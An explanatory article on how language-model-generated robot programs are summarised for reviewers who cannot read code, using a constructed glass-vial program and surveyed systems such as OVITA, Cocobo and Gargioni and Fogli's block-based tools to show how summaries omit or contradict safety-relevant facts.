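# Plain-language summaries of generated robot programs for reviewers who do not program

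## The generated program, its reviewer and the summary between them

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a robot program from a request in ordinary words. Before the program runs, a reviewer approves or rejects it. The reviewer is someone who does not read code, perhaps a lab technician, a pharmacist or a machine operator. The software therefore shows the reviewer a summary, which is any description of the program that takes the place of the code, whether prose, a list of steps, a flowchart or a set of labelled graphical blocks. The reviewer relies entirely on this summary to decide whether the program should run.

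*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes coding agents (language models that write code, run it and revise it) that now write, test and repair programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. Li and colleagues argue that programs are becoming easy to produce, while trustworthy evidence about what they do remains hard to get. A robot program doesn't come with a suite of tests, as ordinary software usually does, so someone has to run it on the robot or in a simulator and then judge what happened. Asking a person to read a summary takes very little effort by comparison, which is presumably part of its appeal, but the value of that reading depends on what the summary contains.

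### What the model writes

Most of a generated robot program consists of calls to ready-made skills. Engineers first prepare these skills as a library of plainly named functions, such as one that finds an object, one that moves the arm and one that closes the gripper. The model receives the list of functions, usually with a few sample requests and the code for them, and writes new code using the same functions. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) named this approach in *Code as Policies*, and *CaP-X* (2026) still defines it in nearly the same terms, as a model generating executable control programs from primitives for perception and control.

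The library can be very small. In *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023) gave their robots eight skills: reporting where the robot is, listing the rooms, checking whether an object is in the room, going somewhere, asking a person a multiple-choice question, speaking a message, picking an object up and putting it down. Programs produce more complex behavior by combining calls to these skills. A condition ("if") makes a step depend on something the robot senses, and a loop repeats steps once per item ("for") or until something becomes true ("while").

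In one example from Liang and colleagues, the task is to move a Coke can a bit to the right. A loop in the code sends the gripper to the can until the can is in the gripper. The gripper then closes, shifts by 0.1 along one axis and opens. The loop has no limit on attempts, so if the can has rolled out of reach, nothing in these lines stops the arm from trying to reach it indefinitely.

The model also supplies numbers that the user did not specify. In another example, the user asked it to repeat a movement "but faster", and the speed in the code went from 0.1 to 0.2. That may be a sensible choice, but the user did not make it and, without reading the code, may never learn that a number was chosen.

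Some of the robot's behaviour is not in the program text. If a *Code as Policies* program calls a function that does not exist yet, the software has the model write it, then repeats this for any undefined functions inside the new one, so a single readable line can depend on several layers of code. Li and colleagues note that the skills in the library are increasingly learned policies, which are neural networks trained to carry out a motion. A line that calls such a policy names the motion without specifying it. Rules can also be in the library's documentation. For the robots of Hu and colleagues, the description of the pick skill includes the rule that the robot can hold only one object at a time, and programs do not have to repeat it.

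Before running a program, Liang and colleagues' software checks it for import statements, certain special variables and two Python commands that execute arbitrary text. These checks protect the computer but do not cover the robot's speed or force. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct.

Summarizing a program before the run also requires that the program exist by then. In some systems the model issues one action, waits for the result and then chooses the next. Li and colleagues' definition of a program excludes this arrangement because nothing specifies the behaviour ahead of time. For the same reason, a reviewer has nothing to approve.

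### Who reviews it

*A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) lists industrial workers, healthcare workers, caregivers, elderly adults and store workers among the people for whom researchers have built robot programming tools. The specialists in that list may have scientific training, but they tend to have little or no background in programming or robotics. Learning Python would not be enough, because programming a robot with the most widely used research framework also requires an understanding of reference frames, motion planning and kinematics (the geometry of how the joints move the arm).

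In a workshop, the reviewer might be the operator of a packing line. The robot maker KUKA (2025) wants one sentence, asking the robot to take boxes from a conveyor and stack them in three layers, to produce a working program within minutes. The program would go to the robot's controller after validation in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the installation. KUKA has not reached this goal, and its assistant still requires some basic knowledge of robot programming. ABB's *Robot programming made faster, easier, and more accessible* contains a similar warning about ABB's assistant. For these two vendors, at least, reviewers with no programming knowledge are users to design for but not yet typical customers.

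In *Integrating ChatGPT with Blockly for End-User Development of Robot Tasks*, Gargioni and Fogli (2024) mention a version of their system for pharmacists who define robot tasks for preparing personalized medicines. Karli, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed *Alchemist* with life-science laboratories in mind, where any change to an experimental protocol otherwise requires a robotics expert. The model in *Alchemist* produces both code and an explanation, but the chat window shows only the explanation. Karli and colleagues kept the code editor closed until the user opens it so that panels and code would not overwhelm people.

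Researchers disagree about how readable the code is, though both views can be true of the same file, depending on who reads it. Liang and colleagues list interpretability as an advantage of their method, because the robot's plans are code. In *RoboCritics*, Kim, White and colleagues (2026) describe model-written robot code as opaque and hard to verify, especially for novices. They have in mind lab technicians and healthcare professionals who know their own field well but have no experience controlling a physical robot.

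### The reader assumed in 2023

*ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure that Karli and colleagues later built on. Engineers define the function library, and someone writes a prompt that describes the task and lists the permitted functions. The user then evaluates the code "either through direct analysis or through simulation" and sends corrections back to the model. According to Microsoft's project page for the paper, the code goes onto the robot when the user is happy with the solution.

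Vemprala and colleagues hoped that this user might be "potentially non-technical", but one of their own conversations with the model suggests how hard that would be. The task was to fly a drone to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The user replied in English that the model's code was wrong because it did not use the current yaw angle (the direction in which the drone faces) when computing the next step, and pointed out that the library had a function for reading it. Vemprala and colleagues describe this as high-level textual feedback, but it is hard to see how anyone could have written it without reading the code and knowing the library.

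The paper's household example has a less conspicuous problem. In the first listing, a robot making an omelette cracks the eggs, oils the pan, pours in the mixture, goes to the stove, turns it on and prints "Enjoy your omelette!", but never turns the stove off. The listing is meant to illustrate good prompting, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished product. A programmer could notice the missing call, but someone who has read only that the robot cooks the eggs on the stove has no particular reason to wonder whether it turns the stove off.

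Gargioni and Fogli explicitly state the 2023 assumption that the user must be able to understand the generated code and suggest changes. They dropped it and showed their users graphical blocks instead of code.

Without the code, a reviewer cannot analyze the program directly, so only simulation remains of the 2023 procedure's two ways to evaluate a program. A simulated run covers one starting situation. If the simulated bench has objects on it and nobody nearby, the run gives no information about an empty bench or a passer-by. The summary now has to supply that information, which it did not have to do when it accompanied the code. An error in the summary can now lead reviewers to approve a program they would have rejected with better information. Corrections also become harder, since reviewers can object only to things they know about. A reviewer who had read that the drone flies to the goal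 and avoids obstacles would not have raised the yaw angle as a problem.

### An example with glass vials

The program below is a constructed example. No language model wrote it, and no robot has run it. In it, an arm moves glass vials from a bench to a rack. The code includes units for clarity, though a real program would normally have bare numbers.

```
vials = detect("glass vial")
for vial in vials:
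    while not holding:
        pick(vial, force=40 N, speed=0.8 m/s)
    if a person is within 0.5 m:
        set_speed(0.25 m/s)
    place(rack, speed=0.8 m/s)
```

One rule belongs to the robot's function library and does not appear in the program: **a speed given inside a call overrides `set_speed`**.

A safety-relevant fact is a statement about what the code does that bears on harm. This program has seven.

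1. The arm picks up vials at 0.8 m/s.
2. The gripper holds the glass with a force of 40 N, roughly the weight of a 4 kg object.
3. When a pick fails, the arm tries again, without limit.
4. The program treats a person as near at a distance of 0.5 m.
5. The program checks for a person only once per vial, after the pick.
6. The arm places the vial at 0.8 m/s even with a person near, because the speed inside `place` overrides the slowdown.
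7. If the robot finds no vial, the program ends without a message.

Someone who has never programmed could probably guess what most of the words mean, and the speeds, the force and the half-metre threshold are written as numbers. It is harder to see that the program checks for a person only once, because that follows from the order and indentation of the lines. The endless retrying and the silent ending are harder still to notice, because they result from lines that are missing. Even a programmer could not tell from these seven lines alone that the arm fails to slow down, because that requires knowing the override rule.

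The check for a person comes after the `while` loop, so if the arm keeps failing to grip a slippery vial, the program never reaches the check. The arm keeps moving at 0.8 m/s however close anyone stands. Because `pick` and `place` both specify their own speeds, the `set_speed` line has no effect on any movement in the program, although it is the one line that looks like a precaution.

Systems differ in where they store facts such as gripping force. In Gargioni and Fogli's environment, the user enters the force once, when first defining an object, and the software stores it with the object's other data. A vial program would refer to the vial but would not contain the 40 N gripping force, so a summary generated from the program text alone could not include it.

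### Omission, contradiction and divergence

An omission is a safety-relevant fact that the summary leaves out. "The robot picks up each glass vial and places it in the rack" omits the 40 N grip, among other things. The sentence is true, so a person comparing it with the code would find no error. Finding an omission requires a list of the facts that should be there. With the seven facts written down, anyone can score a summary of the vial program by counting how many it states correctly.

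A contradiction is a statement in the summary that is false of the code. "The robot slows down when a person is within half a metre" is a contradiction because the arm places the vial at 0.8 m/s regardless. A person or a model could easily make this mistake, since the code contains a line that appears to slow the arm. "If a person is within half a metre, the program sets the speed to 0.25 m/s" describes that line correctly but leaves out the override, so it is classed as an omission. A reviewer could easily come away from either sentence expecting a slower arm.

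Divergence is any difference, by omission or contradiction, between what the summary leads the reviewer to expect and what the robot will do. Suppose the summary reads "The robot moves all the vials to the rack" and doesn't mention what happens if the camera fails to recognize any of them. When that happens, the program ends at once, the rack stays empty and no message appears.

All three terms compare a summary with a program, but a program can go wrong in ways that its text does not show. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026), a paper on programs for ABB's industrial robots, treats reachability, the geometry of the arm's path and the way the gripper releases an object as properties of execution as well as of code. For example, a summary could state all seven facts correctly without warning the reviewer that the rack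 might be a few centimetres beyond the arm's reach.

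## Free-text explanations written by a language model

The most direct way to summarize a program is to give it to a language model and ask for a description in ordinary prose. Free-text explanations can cover any program and use words that a pharmacist or machine operator already knows. But a language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, so the explanation's accuracy depends heavily on what the model is given.

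The model that wrote the program may also explain it, as in Karli and colleagues' laboratory system *Alchemist*. Other systems call a second model to explain the finished code. The second model isn't necessarily an independent check, because it may be given the first model's plan or code comments and so start from the first model's account of what the code does.

### What the explaining model receives

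If the explaining model receives only the seven lines of the vial program, without the library documentation that contains the override rule, it cannot determine that the arm does not slow down near a person. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), which presents a dataset of questions that people would ask robots, makes the more general point that the questions a language model can answer depend on the information available to it.

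Even code on its own contains statements of intent, because the model that wrote it also chose variable names, comments and printed messages that describe in ordinary words what the code is supposed to do. Experiments on general software suggest that models rely on such words too much. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) gave functions misleading names borrowed from other functions. In one case, the model continued a partial program according to the names and ignored the operations. In an example from *CodeCrash* (2025), a model traced a program correctly step by step, then treated a printed message as part of the logic. A fixed piece of text inside the program also seems to have caused a false summary in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026).

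Some systems also give the explaining model a list of parameters, which ordinary software extracts from the code by fixed rules. For the vial program, the list would contain 40 N, 0.8 m/s (twice), 0.5 m and 0.25 m/s. The values are exact copies, but the list does not show that no movement in the program uses 0.25 m/s. It also does not show that the retry limit is missing, because there is no value to extract.

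Giving the model the user's request as well as the code is riskier. Suppose the user asked for the robot to put the vials in the rack and slow down when someone is close, but the code never slows the robot down. The model could still write that the robot does both, since it could produce that sentence from the request alone. The reviewer is unlikely to question the explanation because it matches what the user wanted.

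Including the request is still useful because a model can identify the choices that the user never made, such as the 40 N grip, only by comparing the request with the code. Evidence from general Python programs suggests that these choices are a major source of bugs. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected about 200 bugs from each of two recent models on 148 programming tasks, then identified those that a person could recognize from a plain-language description of the code. Underspecified requests were the largest source of these recognizable bugs, at 43.6% to 46.7%. The model had filled a gap with a plausible choice, for example by dropping records that the user expected to keep or by silently returning a fallback value where the user might have wanted an error message. An explanation that merely restates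 the request will leave out all of these choices.

Yuan and colleagues warn that subtle deviations from the request can be lost in a model-written summary before the user can inspect them. Their system first translates the code into readable text, mostly by fixed rules, and only then uses a language model to compare that text with the request. Because of this order, the wording of the request is unlikely to influence the description.

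### A plan written before the code

Many systems have the model write a plan in ordinary language before it writes the code. This plan describes only what the model is going to attempt, so it may be inaccurate as a summary of the finished code, even though it is already in prose the reviewer can read. For example, the plan for the vial program could include "Slow down if a person is near," and that line would remain however badly the code carried it out.

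Software researchers treat the step from plan to code as a separate source of errors. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) describes information loss between a model that plans and another that writes the code. Part of its remedy is an extra check in which a model judges whether the code follows the plan's core concepts and handles the edge cases the plan lists, and code that fails is sent back for revision. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the quality of a plan, or of similar intermediate text, did not always match the correctness of the resulting code. A reviewer therefore cannot conclude from a good plan that the program is correct.

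A description made from the finished code can also be false. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) raises this concern about the descriptions that coding agents write for their own changes in ordinary software projects. The advantage of such a description is that it is based on the program that will run. If an engineer changes a speed from 0.8 m/s to 0.4 m/s, a new description can include the new speed, while the old plan stays the same.

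If the explaining model receives both the plan and the code and the two disagree, its explanation may be based on either one, and the reviewer cannot tell which. The instructions could require the model to describe the code and list every point where the plan differs from it.

### OVITA from request to feedback

*OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a robot system with a separate language model for explaining code. It changes a robot's existing path, which is a list of waypoints, each with three coordinates and a speed. A user looks at the path and types an instruction, such as asking a drone to approach a person slowly and closely, or a ground robot to stop near a table for ten more time steps.

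The software puts this instruction into a fixed template. The template defines the coordinate system, sets rules for smooth transitions and describes functions for reading the path and finding objects. It also contains two sample plans that show the expected format. The user or a model that interprets images describes the scene, and an object detector adds the objects' positions and sizes.

Maurya and colleagues had a language model write a high-level plan and Python code in a single response, which they observed gave more consistent results than generating the two separately. This makes a mismatch between plan and code less likely, but the model still writes the plan to guide the code rather than deriving it from the finished code.

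Next, the software parses the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program's parts, and uses it to clean up the code and extract the key parameters. A Python interpreter runs the code and produces a new list of waypoints. The robot does not have to move for this, because the program outputs a path.

The explaining model receives the code, the high-level plan and the extracted parameters. It is instructed to summarize the method, the function and value of each key parameter, and the assumptions behind the changes to the path. The project page, *Human interactive Robotics*, describes the result as an explanation "in simple terms". The listed inputs do not include the original request, but the plan is a more detailed version of it, so much of the request's wording can still reach the explanation.

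The user sees the explanation together with the plan, the parameters and a plot of the old and new paths. The user can then type a correction and choose whether it applies to the original path or the current one. Maurya and colleagues added this choice because they found that feedback such as "go further left" could refer to either.

OVITA's code finishes running before the robot moves, so the plot can show users the complete planned path. A single plot could not show a reviewer every outcome of the vial program, because that program makes decisions while it runs.

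### The cassette program

Maurya and colleagues print the code for one instruction, "Move closer to the cassette while maintaining a constant speed throughout." The version below is condensed, omits the comments, and places all the changes under the `if`, which appears to be the intended logic.

```
trajectory = get_trajectory()
objects = detect_objects()
cassette = first object named "cassette", or None
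if cassette:
    factor = 0.1
    for point in trajectory:
        for coordinate in x, y, z:
            point[coordinate] += factor * (cassette[coordinate] - point[coordinate])
        point[velocity] = 1.0
modified_trajectory = trajectory
```

For a waypoint *p* and a cassette at *c*, the new waypoint is *p* + 0.1(*c* − *p*), which equals 0.9*p* + 0.1*c*. Each waypoint ends up at 90% of its former distance from the cassette. A useful explanation would have to state at least these facts:

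- Every waypoint moves a tenth of the way toward the cassette. One that was a metre away moves 10 cm, and one that was 20 cm away moves 2 cm.
- The first and last waypoints move too, so the robot no longer finishes where it did before.
- The height changes along with the other coordinates. A path that passed above the cassette now passes lower.
- The code sets no minimum distance from the cassette and does not use the cassette's size.
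- The speed becomes 1.0 at every waypoint, including the last, whatever it was before. The user asked for a constant speed but did not choose this one.
- If the detector finds no cassette, the path and the speeds stay the same, and no message appears.

The following explanation is a constructed example: "The program brings the path closer to the cassette, using a proximity factor of 0.1, and keeps the velocity constant at 1.0." It is true, and it covers the method and both parameter values, which are most of what OVITA's instructions call for. But it gives the proximity factor without explaining its effect on the robot, so a reader who doesn't program could hardly work out that the end of the path has moved.

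The instruction to list assumptions could help here. Maurya and colleagues point out that one person who asks for a larger distance from a cup may want to shift only the nearby waypoints, while another may want to shift them all. The cassette program shifts them all, and a reviewer can object to that assumption more easily if the explanation states it.

The comments in the original listing are less helpful. One describes the factor as "controlling the strength of proximity", and another describes the speed line as an adaptation "to move at constant velocity". Both give the purpose of the code. If someone changed the factor to −0.1, the path would move away from the cassette, but the comment would still refer to proximity.

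Regardless of the explanation, a separate, optional constraint module computes a smooth path that stays close to the adapted one, remains within the workspace, avoids obstacles and respects a maximum speed. If that maximum is below 1.0, an explanation that correctly reports the speed in the code is wrong about the robot's actual speed.

### What the OVITA ratings measured

Maurya and colleagues tested the system on 230 paths with each of three language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fifteen robotics experts and 15 non-experts made 690 evaluations. A participant first received an adapted path and could refine it through feedback. A different participant then judged the result, so that nobody graded their own corrections.

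This second participant could rotate the path in an interactive 3D view and also saw the feedback and the code explanation. The scale ran from 1, "completely wrong", to 5, "completely correct". A 4 or 5 counted as a success, and the average success rate was 81.4%. Participants also rated how useful the explanations were for understanding the changes, using the same five-point scale, and this interpretability score averaged 4.1.

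The interpretability score measures perceived usefulness. Maurya and colleagues do not report comparing the explanations with the code, which would have been necessary to determine whether the explanations were true. They also did not plant errors to test whether the explanations would reveal them. For example, if the factor were changed to −0.1, an explanation might still describe a path that moves closer to the cassette, and a rater might find it clear and helpful, at least until they noticed that the plot showed a different path.

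The plot makes the score harder to interpret in another way. Raters saw the plotted path and the explanation together, so the plot may have contributed to a high score for understanding. A confident explanation could also have made a doubtful path look correct. Separating these effects would require one group that saw only the plot and another that saw only the text.

Maurya and colleagues also write that explanations with parameters help users identify missteps. The claim is plausible, but their support for it is an example in which feedback led to a better path. Experiments would need to count the errors that lay readers miss to establish how often they find errors in a summary. Newer models may well write more accurate explanations than those of 2024, but a usefulness rating would not measure that accuracy.

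### Other robot systems with a lay reviewer

*User-on-the-Loop for Human-Robot Interaction*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino (Della Corte, 2026), assumes the same kind of user but does not use a model to explain the program. It closely follows the 2023 procedure of Vemprala and colleagues. A GPT model turns a request into Python-like pseudocode made of library functions such as `locate_object()` and `pick_object()`. The user inspects the pseudocode or watches a simulation, and can send corrections up to three times before a real arm carries out the task.

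Della Corte wants this user to ask whether the robot picks the right object, whether it puts it in the right place, whether any steps are missing, and whether the steps are in a reasonable order. A person with no programming experience could probably answer the first two questions from the simulation. None of the four is about speed or force, and the system deliberately keeps low-level details such as controller settings out of the pseudocode. The gripper opening, for instance, is in a separate catalogue of objects.

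Della Corte's thesis reports a percentage of "Correct Steps", based on comparing the generated pseudocode with a reference solution for each of nine tasks. The score ranged from 85% for GPT-4.1 with no examples in the prompt, leaving out one task that it failed, to 98.9% for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with two examples. These scores measure how well the models planned, not how accurately they explained a program, since there was no explanation to assess. The "non-technical user" in the experiments was Della Corte, who had also built the core of the system. Della Corte acknowledges this limitation and proposes a study with about 100 non-technical users.

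*Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026) also offers users the generated script itself as readable text that they can inspect and refine. Their review does not depend on the accuracy of a prose explanation, but they have to be able to read the script.

Other systems produce prose explanations of a robot's situation, abilities or recent history, rather than of a program awaiting approval. In Abbas and Beleznai's *TalkWithMachines* (2024), a language model describes the current state of a simulated robot arm and its surroundings. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) covers a hospital patrol robot and a kitchen assistant that answer questions about their abilities and about what happened in the past five minutes. In one version, a first model writes the answer and a second adapts it to what the user already knows. Accuracy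 results for either system would not carry over to explanations of code. The two-model arrangement could suit lay reviewers, but each rewrite could also drop a speed or a condition.

*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) describes a "Plan Explainer" that produces its text with fixed rules, not a language model. The system derives a robot plan from a video of a person doing a task, and the rules turn each numerical pose into three short labels. For example, a cup's final position might be described as "plate center, touching, turning 90°". The system uses a language model only when the user asks for changes to the plan.

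Ten people used this system to extend a tray-cleaning plan, and all of them ended with a working plan. They made 24 requests, and rated the model's response as partly satisfying for four and unsatisfactory for three. Merlo and colleagues measured satisfaction and usability, but did not test whether readers understood the poses correctly from the labels. Fixed rules prevent invented poses, but they still discard detail. In these experiments, anything more than 1 cm higher than its reference point counted as "above", so a jug 2 cm over the rim of a glass and one 15 cm over it would get the same label.

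## Step lists, flowcharts, blocks and readable task languages

Fixed rules like those behind Merlo and colleagues' labels can also describe a whole program. They usually produce a structured view, such as a list of steps, a flowchart, a set of graphical blocks or a program in a very small language. This looks more exact than a paragraph of prose. Whether it deserves more trust depends on how the software made it and on what the robot runs, neither of which a reviewer can see on the screen.

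Some software converts the program into a view by fixed rules (deterministic conversion), so the same program always gives the same view. Other software has a language model write the view, and a box in a flowchart can then be false for the same reasons as a sentence. The robot may run separate code that the view only describes, or it may run the data from which the software draws the view, in which case there is no separate code for the view to contradict.

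### Cocobo's flowcharts

*Cocobo* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which GPT-4 writes both the program and its flowchart. The robot is a Temi, a service robot that drives to named places and talks to people. Its programs use only five commands: waiting for a wake word, going somewhere, saying something, asking something and detecting whether a person is in front of it.

The user describes the desired service in a chat. After each message, the model replies with a list of the requirements it has inferred, and it writes code only after the user confirms the list. This step list takes about a minute to read and can expose a misunderstanding early. But because the user confirms it before the code exists, it describes only what the program is intended to do.

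After the confirmation, the model writes the code, a flowchart and a prose explanation. The drawing software requires the flowchart in JSON, a text format for structured data, which makes the chart long and full of details unrelated to the robot. Ge and colleagues had trouble getting stable output of that length from the model, so they had it convert the code into Mermaid, a compact notation in which `A --> B` draws an arrow between two boxes. An ordinary script then converts the Mermaid to JSON. The script follows fixed rules, but its chart can only contain the boxes that the model wrote.

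Each box in Cocobo has a properties panel containing a sentence about what the robot does at that point, whereas most visual programming tools put the actual parameters there. The user can rewrite the sentence, add or delete boxes and redraw arrows, then press a button to have the model write new code to match. This step also depends on the model, so the new code may not reflect an edit as intended.

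Using prose for a Temi program loses little, because most of the parameters are place names and sentences to speak. But an arm's parameters include speeds and forces. If the same method converted the vial program from the opening section, the model could write a box that reads "Slow down if a person is near", and the reviewer would face the same contradiction as in a prose explanation.

Ge and colleagues tested Cocobo with 16 people aged 16 to 30 who had limited programming experience. The participants programmed a robot to patrol and remind late workers to leave, to give a tour of an exhibition, and to guide expected visitors while also handling unknown ones. Everyone finished all three tasks, and 10 did so within the 25 minutes allowed for each. The tool scored 72.3 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which 68 is about average. Twelve participants found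 the flowchart intuitive. Three found it hard without basic programming knowledge and complained of confusing repetition in updates, and one could not tell what an update had changed.

For reviewers, the complaint about updates matters more than the usability score. The model regenerates the chart after every change and may reword boxes whose code stayed the same. A reviewer who approved the previous version then has to reread the whole chart to find one new step. Newer models would probably give steadier output than GPT-4 did, but whether the chart matched the code would still depend on the model.

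Participants could also run their programs on the robot at any time, so their success does not show that the flowchart alone would have been enough. Ge and colleagues did not count how often a chart misdescribed its code. One participant liked that the model added interactions they had not considered. Such additions are fairly harmless on a tour robot, but others, like the 40 N grip in the vial program, may not be.

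### Blocks that the robot runs

A block view shows each action, loop or condition as a labelled graphical block. In Gargioni and Fogli's system, the language model only fills in a description of the task and does not draw the blocks or write the robot's code.

In one example, the user wants a robot to pick up each of five highlighters from a desk, shake it so the tip doesn't dry out, and drop it in a box. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo, discusses the request with the user, then fills in a JSON description with the object, action, location and number of repetitions. Parsing functions with fixed rules turn this into data for Blockly, Google's library of puzzle-like programming blocks. The user sees a Repeat block with Pick, Processing and Place steps inside it. After the user confirms, a Python template uses the same data to make the corresponding calls to the robot.

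Gargioni and Fogli introduced their own JSON format because the model could not always produce valid Blockly data. This design leaves less to the model, which arguably also makes it safer.

Here the blocks and the robot's movements come from the same data, which removes one source of divergence. Cocobo's flowchart and code are separate texts that a model has to keep in agreement. If the model here misunderstands the request and enters four repetitions instead of five, the block shows a 4 and the robot moves four highlighters. The user has a fair chance of noticing the mistake because the block shows what the robot will actually do. Changing the 4 to a 5 changes the data that the robot runs, with no model in between.

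The template can still behave in ways the user doesn't expect, because no block shows the code that controls how the arm searches the work area and what happens if it finds nothing. But the template is the same for every program, so engineers can test it thoroughly once.

### What a block's name leaves out

The database entry for an object contains its gripping force and approach distance, a vertical distance the arm uses when picking the object up. The parsing functions look up the object's name, or a synonym, in the database and attach an identifier to the block. The block on the screen shows only the object's name, but when the program runs, the template uses the identifier to fetch the stored values.

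"Pick highlighter" is therefore true, but it omits both numbers. If someone edits the stored entry after a reviewer approves the program, the grip will change without any change in the picture.

Recorded movements have a similar problem. To define "shaking", the user guides the arm along a path by hand and saves points. The block shows the name the user typed. A reviewer has to trust that the recorded path is a shake and that the arm doesn't swing out over the edge of the bench.

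The developers hid these details on purpose. In *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare*, a doctoral thesis on this line of systems, Gargioni argues that end users think in terms of their own work, so the interface should hide coordinate frames, forces and joint parameters. Hiding them may also be safer, because a technician who sets the force for glass vials once, with a vial in the gripper, probably does a better job than a reviewer who glances at "40 N" in every program. But it is safer only if someone checks the entry, and a reviewer who sees only the blocks can't know whether anyone has.

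### CAPIRCI and PRAISE

This line of work begins with CAPIRCI, which used no large language model. Its chat handled simple commands such as "put 10 flasks in the box" by matching them against a limited set of verb and noun patterns, and its editor prevented users from joining blocks that did not belong together. In an experiment with 20 people who had never programmed a robot, one group used the chat and the blocks, and the other used only the blocks. Gargioni reports that the group with the chat took less time and succeeded more often. Nested Repeat blocks sometimes confused participants, so the vial program, which has one loop inside another, may confuse reviewers too.

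PRAISE adapts the approach for pharmacists who prepare personalized medicines. Every preparation has the same three steps: mixing the ingredients, filling capsules and moving them into a container. A chat based on gpt-3.5-turbo collects the details and should finish with a prose summary. The software then shows three large blocks, one per step.

Users of PRAISE can see more than users of the Blockly system, because they can open a panel on the mixing block that shows the duration, speed, movement pattern and tool. However, the panel shows speed as a slider position rather than in centimetres per second. The task data that Gargioni prints doesn't include the mixing height, because the height is part of the stored mixing action.

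A pharmacist using PRAISE sees a preparation described in both a chat summary and blocks. The model writes the summary and may misstate the task data, while fixed rules produce the blocks from those data. If the two disagree, the pharmacist should trust the blocks.

Nine people from the pharmaceutical field, most of them pharmacists, tried PRAISE over video calls in September 2023. They worked without a robot, and the buttons for taking photos and recording positions returned stored data. One of their five tasks was to check in the graphical view whether the chat had recorded every detail correctly. They then had to change the mixing time from 60 to 120 seconds, swap a spatula for a pestle and enlarge the capsule grid. In a questionnaire about the experience, dependability scored highest, at 2.11 on a scale from −3 to 3. Clarity scored lower but still above average for such products.

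These results don't show that users find errors in the blocks, because the task list contains no planted error. Gargioni argues that the graphical view lets users find and fix the model's hallucinations, but also reports that the prompts prevented all hallucinations in this study, which would mean participants had none to find.

The closest thing to evidence arose by accident. Three participants had named their mixing action "Mixing", so the chat confirmed that it would use the Mixing action for the Mixing step. They noticed the odd wording and looked for an explanation in a side panel that shows the preparation so far, and one of them concluded that the wording was correct. People evidently consult a structured view when a sentence looks strange, but a false sentence that sounds normal would not give them that reason to look.

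### ADMIRABLE

ADMIRABLE is the later version of Gargioni and Fogli's system. In 2024 the chat could not produce nested logic, so it could not have written the vial program. In the thesis version, the chat can produce two levels of nesting, and users can nest blocks by hand as deeply as they like. Gargioni limits the chat deliberately, arguing that people also struggle to put several nested conditions into a sentence.

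The new version also has a digital twin of the arm. Before a simulated run, the user sets a checkbox for whether a condition, such as a sensor signal, counts as true, so checking both branches takes two runs.

Twelve people, including a schoolteacher, a surveyor and two high-school students, tested ADMIRABLE in the laboratory. None had a background in computing or robotics, although three rated their programming knowledge at 3 out of 5. They completed 59 of 60 tasks and gave the system an average usability score of 80.83. The hardest task, building a condition directly from blocks without the chat, accounted for 22 of the 47 retries.

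Those retries show where people struggled to write a program, which is a different skill from reading one. Some of the participants' remarks are better evidence about reading. Two participants saw a 2 in a loop but didn't know whether the robot would run it two times or three. One of them also made sense of a condition by comparing it to an Excel function. Two others accepted the chat's suggestions without checking them fully, and Gargioni quotes their reason: "I trust it, the system knows more than me".

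Most participants said the simulation helped them detect errors, but one found it nearly useless because the blocks were enough. The scenarios again contain no planted errors. Gargioni counts completed tasks and retries, but not errors that participants overlooked, so it is unclear how many wrong programs they would have approved.

### Small languages that a person might read

If reviewers could read the program itself, they would need no separate summary. In *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025) propose Robot Skill Language, in which each line is a keyword and its parameters, such as `forward 5;` or `grasp bottle;`. A language model writes the program, then a compiler checks it and translates it into Python by fixed rules. If the compiler finds an error, such as a missing semicolon or an unknown command,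 the model receives a message in plain words and tries again.

The language has no loops or conditions, so the robot does one line after another. This makes a program easy to follow but rules out anything like the vial program. Some requests also include details that the language can't express. One test request was to grasp a cup "carefully", but the `grasp` command accepts only the name of an object. Someone who reads `grasp cup;` can't tell how hard the gripper will close.

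The guarantees in the paper's title concern the program's form. Of 25 programs generated with GPT-4o, 24 compiled, but only 21 fulfilled the request. The compiler accepts `forward 5;` whether the user wanted five metres or two. Readable code might help a person catch such errors by comparing the program with the request. But Chen and colleagues chose the keywords to make generation easier for language models, and they tested the language only on models, not on human readers.

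*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a framework for household robots with its own control language. The commands are similar, but the language adds Python-style loops and conditions, which make programs harder to read. In one example, the line `forward x;` appears inside a loop, and the reader has to know the current value of `x` to tell how far the robot will move.

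Neither language shows units. In VeBot, `turnleft 90;` means 90 degrees. Chen and colleagues give angles in radians in their test requests, and if their command also takes radians, the same line would make the robot turn about fourteen full circles.

VeBot checks more than grammar. For instance, it rejects a command to drive to a location before the program has started the mapping that navigation needs. During the run, it checks each piece of the program against the latest map before the robot carries it out. If a piece would cause a collision, the language model rewrites it. This may well prevent accidents, but it complicates approval before the run, because the robot can execute lines that the reviewer never saw. Nie and colleagues present their language as a way to make generation easier for models. They report success rates across models and tasks, but even high rates would not show that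 a pharmacist could read the program.

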